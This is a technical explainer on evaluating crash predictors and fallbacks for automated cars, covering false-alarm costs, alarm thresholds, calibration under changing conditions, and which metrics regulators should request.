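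### Too many alarms, or too few

Frequent false alarms can also weaken a human fallback by teaching drivers to ignore the alarm. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes simulator studies in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, and others in which they made little difference. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, drivers who had to ask the car for an explanation obeyed fewer takeover requests when the car's information was right 67% of the time than when it was always right. Drivers who received the explanation automatically obeyed about equally often in both cases.

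If this effect is real, a and s aren't independent. Suppose the hand-written system's 2,000 false alarms lower s from 0.9 to 0.7. The remaining crashes then rise from 4.8 to 6.4, although the predictor is no worse. Earlier alarms give drivers more time but can have the same effect, because more of the threats disappear by themselves. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* warns that alarms for such threats make later ones less credible.

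Rare alarms have the opposite problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but these drivers seem to have expected the car to avoid the object.

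*Do you trust me?* reports another experiment, in which most drivers who had spent a couple of hours in automated driving did not intervene when the car swerved or braked for a sudden hazard. That is less worrying, because the car was already responding. Both results suggest that people soon come to rely on automation that works. A good predictor could therefore increase f in a supervised car, because drivers who expect a warning before every failure may stop watching for the failures the predictor misses.

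### When the fallback is an emergency stop

A car can brake much sooner than a distracted person. Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini tested this with 100 real dashcam recordings of collisions and near-misses, each cut at the last moment when the driver could still have avoided the collision. A simple control program that always braked at 6 metres per second squared avoided a collision in 98 of them.

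This suggests that s could be very high for an emergency stop, but the test favors a high result. The researchers chose moments when a crash was still avoidable, and a forward-facing camera can't record whether a car behind would have had time to stop.

They also paired 89 of the recordings with a hazard-free clip from earlier in the same drive, before the hazard was visible. The control program failed 93% of these hazard-free clips by braking hard unnecessarily, but a test made up only of dangerous clips would have rated it near perfect. Their own planner passed both clips in 39% of the pairs, compared with 45% for the recorded drivers and at most 18% for the other planners.

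There is little evidence on h. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* reports a simulator experiment in which only 6.2% of drivers braked after a false warning, while more than two-thirds took their foot off the accelerator. An automatic emergency stop brakes every time, and probably harder than those drivers did, so its h should be much higher than that of a warning sound. The experiment doesn't show how often anyone would hit the braking car.

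Fleet operators could estimate h from their own logs. They would count the times their cars braked hard after a false alarm, then divide the number of resulting crashes by that count. California's new reports on hard braking could help if they recorded why the car braked.

Testing the predictor and fallback together avoids the need to estimate r and s separately. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) ran simulated trips containing faulty commands, with and without a monitor that could reject them. The share of trips that failed was 56% without the monitor and 27% with it, so the monitor and its fallback prevented about half the failures. Many of these failures were missed checkpoints or entries into restricted areas rather than crashes, but the same kind of test would work for crashes.

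### Choosing a threshold by its cost

The best alarm threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are. The next table gives the crashes that remain for the hand-written system under three invented thresholds, with s = 0.9.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarms per million miles | R if h = 0.0001 | R if h = 0.001 | R if h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | – | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 200 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
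| Medium | 0.8 | 2,000 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 22.8 |
| Loose | 0.95 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 101.5 |

The best threshold is loose if false alarms are nearly harmless and strict if they are dangerous. At h = 0.01, the medium threshold more than doubles the crashes it was meant to prevent. Two driving systems may have different best thresholds, so a fair comparison uses each predictor's own best threshold rather than the same false-alarm rate for both.

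The same reasoning works for a single moment. If the probability of a crash is p, acting on an alarm prevents p · s crashes and causes (1 − p) · h. Acting is worthwhile when

p > h / (s + h)

With s = 0.9 and h = 0.001, the threshold is about 1 in 900, so an alarm can be worth acting on even if it is almost certainly false. In the first example, only 0.6% of the predictor's alarms were real. If every failure were a crash, that predictor would prevent more crashes than it caused, although a car that crashed every 2.8 hours would be too dangerous to ride in. At 10 crashes per million miles, only one in 250,000 of its alarms would be real, and the car would be safer without the predictor.

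The crashes may also differ in severity. If those caused by false alarms do a tenth as much harm as those prevented, the threshold falls to about 1 in 9,000. A car can also match its response to the risk. It might slow down slightly, which has a small h, when the probability is low, and brake hard only when it is high.

### Calibration when the roads or software change

Choosing a threshold this way requires calibrated scores. A predictor is calibrated if failures follow 1% of the moments that it scores at 0.01, 10% of those at 0.1, and so on. Training on equal numbers of failures and safe drives makes the scores far too high for ordinary driving. If only the base rate differs, a developer can correct them:

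real odds = odds from the score × (real failures per safe moment / training failures per safe moment)

If a predictor is trained on equal numbers of failures and non-failures, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a moment is a failure. If only one in 1,000 moments is a failure in real driving, the odds corrected for that rarity are 9 × 1/999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

The correction doesn't work when failures look different, as they may in a new city. The open-source BADAS model had much lower recall for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than for cars, and lower still for animals, which were missing from its training data. In BATON, a model that predicted handovers had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.45 on later drives by familiar drivers, but 0.24 on drives by unfamiliar drivers. For takeover detection, the figures were 0.53 and 0.48. Different base rates may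 explain some of these gaps.

Even a new camera can cause errors. BADAS-3.0 estimates the car's speed from video, and on recordings from Waymo's cars its estimates were only about three-quarters of the true speed. Across six sets of recordings, correcting the scale with ten labelled examples from each cut the average error by 58%. Recalibrating a failure predictor is much slower, because ten speed readings take seconds to collect, while the hand-written system in the example would have to drive a million miles to have ten crashes.

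A developer can partly prepare for a new city by measuring the predictor separately on each type of road and reweighting the results, as with crash rates. The weights for recall are each road type's expected share of failures in the new city, while the weights for the false-alarm rate are each type's expected share of driving.

A software update can make a predictor look worse by fixing the failures that were easiest to predict. Suppose the predictor catches 8 of the hand-written system's 10 crashes, and an update prevents 5 of those 8. The predictor now catches 3 of the remaining 5, so recall falls from 80% to 60%. If the number of false alarms stays the same, precision falls too, even though the system has half as many crashes.

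### What to ask for instead of accuracy

A buyer or regulator who hears that a predictor is "85% accurate" should ask for the figures that determine how many crashes remain.

| Quantity | What to request |
|---|---|
| f | Crashes per million miles without the predictor, for the same software, roads and level of human supervision |
| r | Share of whole failures caught early enough for the actual fallback, with the threshold fixed before the test |
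| s | Share of those failures in which the fallback prevented a crash |
| a | False alarms per hour and per million miles of ordinary driving |
| h | Crashes that followed false alarms, including those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind |

Each figure needs a margin of error. If a predictor caught 16 of 20 failures, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. For the hand-written system, that uncertainty alone would mean the fallback could fail to prevent between 1.5 and 5 crashes per million miles. Showing that h, the probability of a crash per false alarm, is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 false alarms without a crash, by the rule of three.

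The company should also repeat the measurements after each major software update and before entering a new city. If too few new failures have occurred to measure recall, it can still measure false alarms within days. A sudden change in their number would be a reason to delay the launch.

The most convincing evidence would come from a trial in which the predictor controls the fallback in a random half of the cars and only records its alarms in the rest. Showing that the predictor cuts crashes from 10 to 4.8 per million miles would take about 4.3 million miles in each group, which a large fleet can drive in a few weeks. Showing that the difference between the learned system's 4.34 and the hand-written system's 4.8 is not due to chance would take about 340 million miles for each system.
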